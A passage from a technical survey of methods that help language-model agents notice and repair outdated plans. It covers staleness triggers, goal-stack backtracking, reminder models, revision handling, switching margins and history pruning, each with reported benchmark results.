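A formula can trigger replanning without a call to the model. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) use such a formula for simulated robots that rescue objects from fires, floods and wind. Their simulation keeps running while the model computes a decision. At 30 frames per second, a four-second decision takes 120 frames, during which more objects may burn. With this delay included, the share of value that GPT-5 rescued from fires fell from 73% to 35%.

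To save time, their planner lists several objects in the order the robot should rescue them, and the robot works through the list without further planning. The software asks for a new list when the following score reaches 0.6:

Stale = λ_T S_T + λ_A S_A + λ_O S_O + λ_H S_H.

The four S terms measure the time since the plan was made, the robot's own movement, changes in the objects and changes in the hazard. The λs are weights, which Zheng and colleagues do not report. The object term is

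S_O = (sum of w over changed objects) / (sum of w over all objects), with w = 1 + β × value.

An object counts as changed if its position, its visibility or whether it has been rescued differs from when the robot made the plan. Suppose β is 1 and the room holds two objects worth 5 and three worth 1. Their weights are 6, 6, 2, 2 and 2, for a total of 18. If only an object worth 5 moves, S_O is 6/18, or 0.33, and if only an object worth 1 moves, S_O is 2/18, or 0.11.

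This score measures how much has changed, regardless of whether the change affects the plan. It rises when a robot collects objects exactly as planned, and it might barely rise when a fallen shelf blocks the only route. PlanFence's links are more precise because they identify the facts a plan used, but somebody has to record those links.

The robot with the cached list rescued 40% of the value on average, compared with 25% for GPT-3.5 and 21% for GPT-5 when they chose every action. Adding a second model that checked the current action while the robot moved raised the average to 44%. However, the system used versions of GPT-3.5 trained on 1,000 demonstrations by GPT-5, and such training alone raised GPT-3.5's result from 25% to 35%. Zheng and colleagues did not run the system without the staleness score, so the score's contribution is unknown.

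### Verifying goals and going back

Once an agent knows that something is wrong, it still has to find the part of the plan to change. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, have the software keep a stack of goals, with the user's task at the bottom and the current goal on top. Whenever a goal becomes current, an action fails or the situation changes substantially, the model judges whether that goal still serves the task and whether the agent can pursue it now. The software then changes the stack:

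- If the goal is complete, it removes the goal and returns to the one below.
- If the goal no longer serves the task, it drops the goal and also returns to the one below.
- If the goal is useful but blocked, it puts the missing step on top. For "heat the mug", this might be "find the mug".

After two failures in a row, the model also has to name the cause. Depending on the answer, the software adds a missing step, tries again or goes back one level. Going back changes the plan but does not undo any actions.

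In one AppWorld task, the agent had to settle the cost of a shared dinner through a payment app. The ordinary ReAct agent alternated between unauthorised requests, failed logins and documentation searches until it ran out of steps. With the loop, the software added "log in" as a goal in response to the first rejected request, and the agent finished the task.

The table compares success rates for ReAct without and with the loop. The AppWorld results are for its harder set of tasks.

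| Model | AppWorld | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6 → 30.7% | 81.3 → 87.3% | 33.2 → 47.4% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2 → 31.7% | 85.1 → 94.8% | 50.7 → 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1 → 60.0% | 84.3 → 94.8% | 57.8 → 71.6% |

The smallest model gained the most. Part of the improvement may come simply from reflecting on the goal. On 134 ALFWorld tasks, a simpler method that prompts the model to compare its situation with the task came within one completed task of the loop's total for Qwen and within two for GPT-4o.

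The two kinds of check seem to depend on each other. In ALFWorld, Qwen did worse than plain ReAct when the researchers removed either verification (76.1%) or diagnosis after failures (79.9%). Keeping a stack of goals therefore does not improve performance by itself.

Qwen used only 6% more tokens per task in ALFWorld, but about twice as many on the harder AppWorld tasks and 2.4 times as many in ScienceWorld. Liu and colleagues did not test whether using those extra tokens for another attempt would have improved ReAct's results as much.

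The trial is also stronger evidence about missing steps than about stale plans. In AppWorld, the software added a missing step in 34–94% of runs, depending on the model and task set, but went back a level in only 4–27%. Only the agent changes the environment in these benchmarks, so a plan that fails was usually incomplete or wrong from the start.

### Reminders from a second model

An agent may fail even though the fact it needs is in its history. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model to address this. At every step, this model reads the last eight messages and updates a store of facts, past attempts and their outcomes, deleting outdated entries. It then either writes a short reminder for the agent's next decision or does nothing. Each reminder appears only once, so reminders do not build up in the history.

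In one customer-service task, a user claimed to have Gold status with an airline, but the agent had looked up the account and found an ordinary membership. The agent relied on this record when it was given reminders, but without them it paid compensation based on the user's claim.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the reminders in the main trial. They raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. When Opus was also the acting agent, its success rate rose by about 2.5 points on each benchmark.

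Wu and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to good timing, but their comparison gives little support for this. The table shows Sonnet's success across all tasks in τ²-Bench.

| What Sonnet receives | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No help | 55.0% |
| The whole store of memories at every step | 58.6% |
| Advice from Opus without a store | 60.8% |
| A reminder when Opus thinks it useful | 61.2% |
| A reminder at every step | 61.5% |

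Selecting which memories to show seems to help, since showing the whole store did worst of the four kinds of help. But reminding the agent at every step worked as well as choosing when to remind it. Opus's advice without any stored memories was nearly as good. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a stronger model review the agent's work.

The reminders require an extra call to a frontier model at every step. On τ²-Bench, Opus working alone solved 66.2% of the tasks, more than Sonnet did with Opus's help. Someone who can afford to call Opus at every step might do better to use it as the agent.

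Because a smaller reminder model would be cheaper to run, the researchers tried Qwen3.5-27B. It made the acting agent slightly worse until they trained the reminder model for the task. After training, it raised another Qwen model's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 37.6% to 41.1%, or three more tasks out of 85.

### Absorbing a changed request

Sometimes the plan goes stale because the user changes the request midway. Restarting wastes the work done so far, while carrying on may leave actions in place that no longer fit. The Revision Absorber, which Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) present in *Revisable by Design*, chooses how far to go back by sorting actions into four kinds:

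- Actions with no effect on the environment, such as reading a file.
- Actions that the agent can exactly undo, such as creating a file.
- Actions that it can only compensate for, such as sending an email and then a correction.
- Irreversible actions, such as making a final payment.

When a new request arrives, the software goes through the compensable and irreversible actions in order and asks a model whether each one still fits. At the first conflict, it stops and reverses or compensates for that action and all later ones as far as possible. It then cuts the history back to just before the conflict and lets the agent plan again from there. Cutting at this point is meant to remove the conflicting action without discarding work that is still valid.

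Zhai and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-V3 on simulated event planning, travel booking and report writing. A model rated the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new request | Quality | Actions discarded | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |
| Add it to the history and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.8 | 136,800 |
| Restart | 3.17 | 11.4 | 116,600 |
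| Agent knew it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |

The Absorber came close to a restart in quality and discarded far fewer actions, but used 17% more tokens. The test's design almost guaranteed the difference in discarded actions. The new request always arrived right after the agent's first action that it could not exactly undo, and always contradicted that action, so there was rarely more than one action to take back.

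The Absorber's benefit depended on the request and the model. When the user only added a requirement, carrying on did just as well. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the Absorber scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the request (2.08) and worse than restarting (2.48).

Using a simulated model with fixed behaviour, Zhai and colleagues also varied when the request arrived, how often it changed and how long the plan was. They report 29,310 such runs, compared with about 1,500 with real models. In the simulated runs with a very late change, the Absorber discarded 2.1 actions and a restart discarded 7.7. These results show how the rule counts discarded actions, but not how well a real model would plan afterwards.

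### Margins and minimum holds

All these remedies encourage an agent to reconsider its plan, which could make plan thrashing worse. Howard's *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes this problem in a grid-navigation planner. If the planner rates two routes almost equally, tiny changes in those ratings can make it alternate between them. Howard measures how much a plan changes by counting the edits that turn the old list of steps into the new one, then dividing by the plan's length. Three edits to a 12-step plan give 0.25. A high value combined with frequent replanning suggests thrashing.

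Howard proposes two rules to keep an agent from switching plans too often. The agent switches only if the new plan is better by a set margin, and once it switches, it keeps the new plan for a minimum time.

A constructed example shows how a margin works with a staleness trigger. An agent with a mug stands in the middle of a corridor, ten steps from a microwave at either end. A display shows the expected wait at each. Under the staleness trigger, the agent compares its plans only when at least half of the facts behind the current plan have changed, which here means at least one of the two waits. Under the margin, it switches only if switching saves at least four steps.

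Suppose the wait is zero on the left and three steps on the right, so the agent goes left. After one step, the waits swap. Going left now takes 9 + 3 = 12 steps and going right takes 11. Both waits have changed, so the trigger fires. Without a margin, the agent turns round to save one step. When it is back in the middle, the waits have swapped again, so it turns left. If they keep swapping at every step, it never reaches either microwave. The trigger can't prevent this, because the waits really do change. With the margin, the agent ignores the one-step saving and reaches the left microwave after ten steps.

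Now suppose both waits are zero at first and the agent again goes left, but a queue forms there. With every step the agent takes, the expected wait on the left grows by three steps. After t steps, the remaining times are

left: (10 − t) + 3t = 10 + 2t, and right: 10 + t.

Switching therefore saves t steps. Without a margin, the agent turns after one step and reaches the right microwave in 1 + 11 = 12 steps. With the margin, it turns only after four steps and arrives in 4 + 14 = 18. The margin prevented thrashing in the first case but adds six steps in the second.

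A margin of two steps would have stopped the thrashing and added only two steps in the second case. The margin should therefore be slightly larger than the usual fluctuations in the estimates. Tewari's suggestion of penalizing an agent for each changed action works similarly, but the margin grows with the size of the change.

Replacing the margin with a minimum hold of five steps would also stop the thrashing, but the agent would need 20 steps when the queue forms. A hold is riskier than a margin if a plan becomes impossible. If the left microwave breaks down after one step, an agent with only a margin turns at once, while one with a hold walks four more steps towards the broken microwave. A hold therefore needs an exception for plans that can no longer work.

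Howard's planner can calculate how much a new route would save, but a language agent usually has to guess. With poorer estimates, the agent needs a larger margin before switching plans, which delays more of the changes worth making.

The same trade-off appears in Zheng and colleagues' robots, which use a language model. In one fire, the agent using GPT-5 wasted time repeatedly changing its target. The agent with a cached list stayed on course and rescued objects worth more in total, but it could pass objects within easy reach. The agent with a second model checking its actions picked up a nearby object before crossing the room.

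### When shortening the history helps

Deleting old text is the simplest remedy, and experiments on it seem to give conflicting results. The table shows results from Wan and colleagues, Mehta and Datta, Mouseli and Moayedi, Sun and Zhang, and Gumaan.

| What the software deleted | Did the agent still need it? | Model | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rounds in a maze | Hardly, as each observation gave the position and goal | Qwen3-8B | Score rose from 39 to 83 |
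| Old rounds in ALFWorld | Yes, to know where it had looked | GPT-4o-mini | Score fell from 62.0 to 54.5 |
| All but the instructions and last four messages in ALFWorld | Yes | Llama-3.1-70B | Success fell from 56.7% to 22.0% |
| Memories that the model judged stale | No, as it could see the whole lake | GPT-4o | Falls into holes dropped from 74.4% to 31.6% |
| Notes on a file's lock, after the lock switched | No, the notes were out of date | Qwen3-8B | Wrong moves fell from 31 to 10 |
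| Notes on a file's lock, with no switch | Yes | Qwen3-8B | Wrong moves rose from 3 to 19 |
| A failed tool call and its error | Yes, to avoid repeating it | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Exact repeats rose from 31% to 80% of failed actions |

The results depended mostly on whether the agent could get the deleted information elsewhere. The current observation supplied most of it in the maze and on the lake, but not in a household search. The file-lock test is the clearest evidence because it used the same model and the same kind of note in both cases.

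The amount deleted also matters. Mehta and Datta kept only four messages, or about two rounds, while Wan and colleagues' agents saw about six rounds on average. The heavier deletion may partly explain the much larger loss in Mehta and Datta's test, though the models also differed.

Stronger models may benefit less from these remedies. Across Wan and colleagues' eight environments, clearing the history added an average of 14.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 10.9 for Llama 3.1 8B and 6.5 for GPT-4o-mini. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and many of these experiments used small or older models.

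Tests with rewritten histories by Pakhomov and colleagues suggest that shortening the history is also risky when the deleted text describes an action whose effects remain. The Revision Absorber reduces this risk by reversing or compensating for actions when it deletes their record. PlanFence stores the inputs a plan relies on outside the prompt, so software could shorten the history and still check the plan against those inputs.
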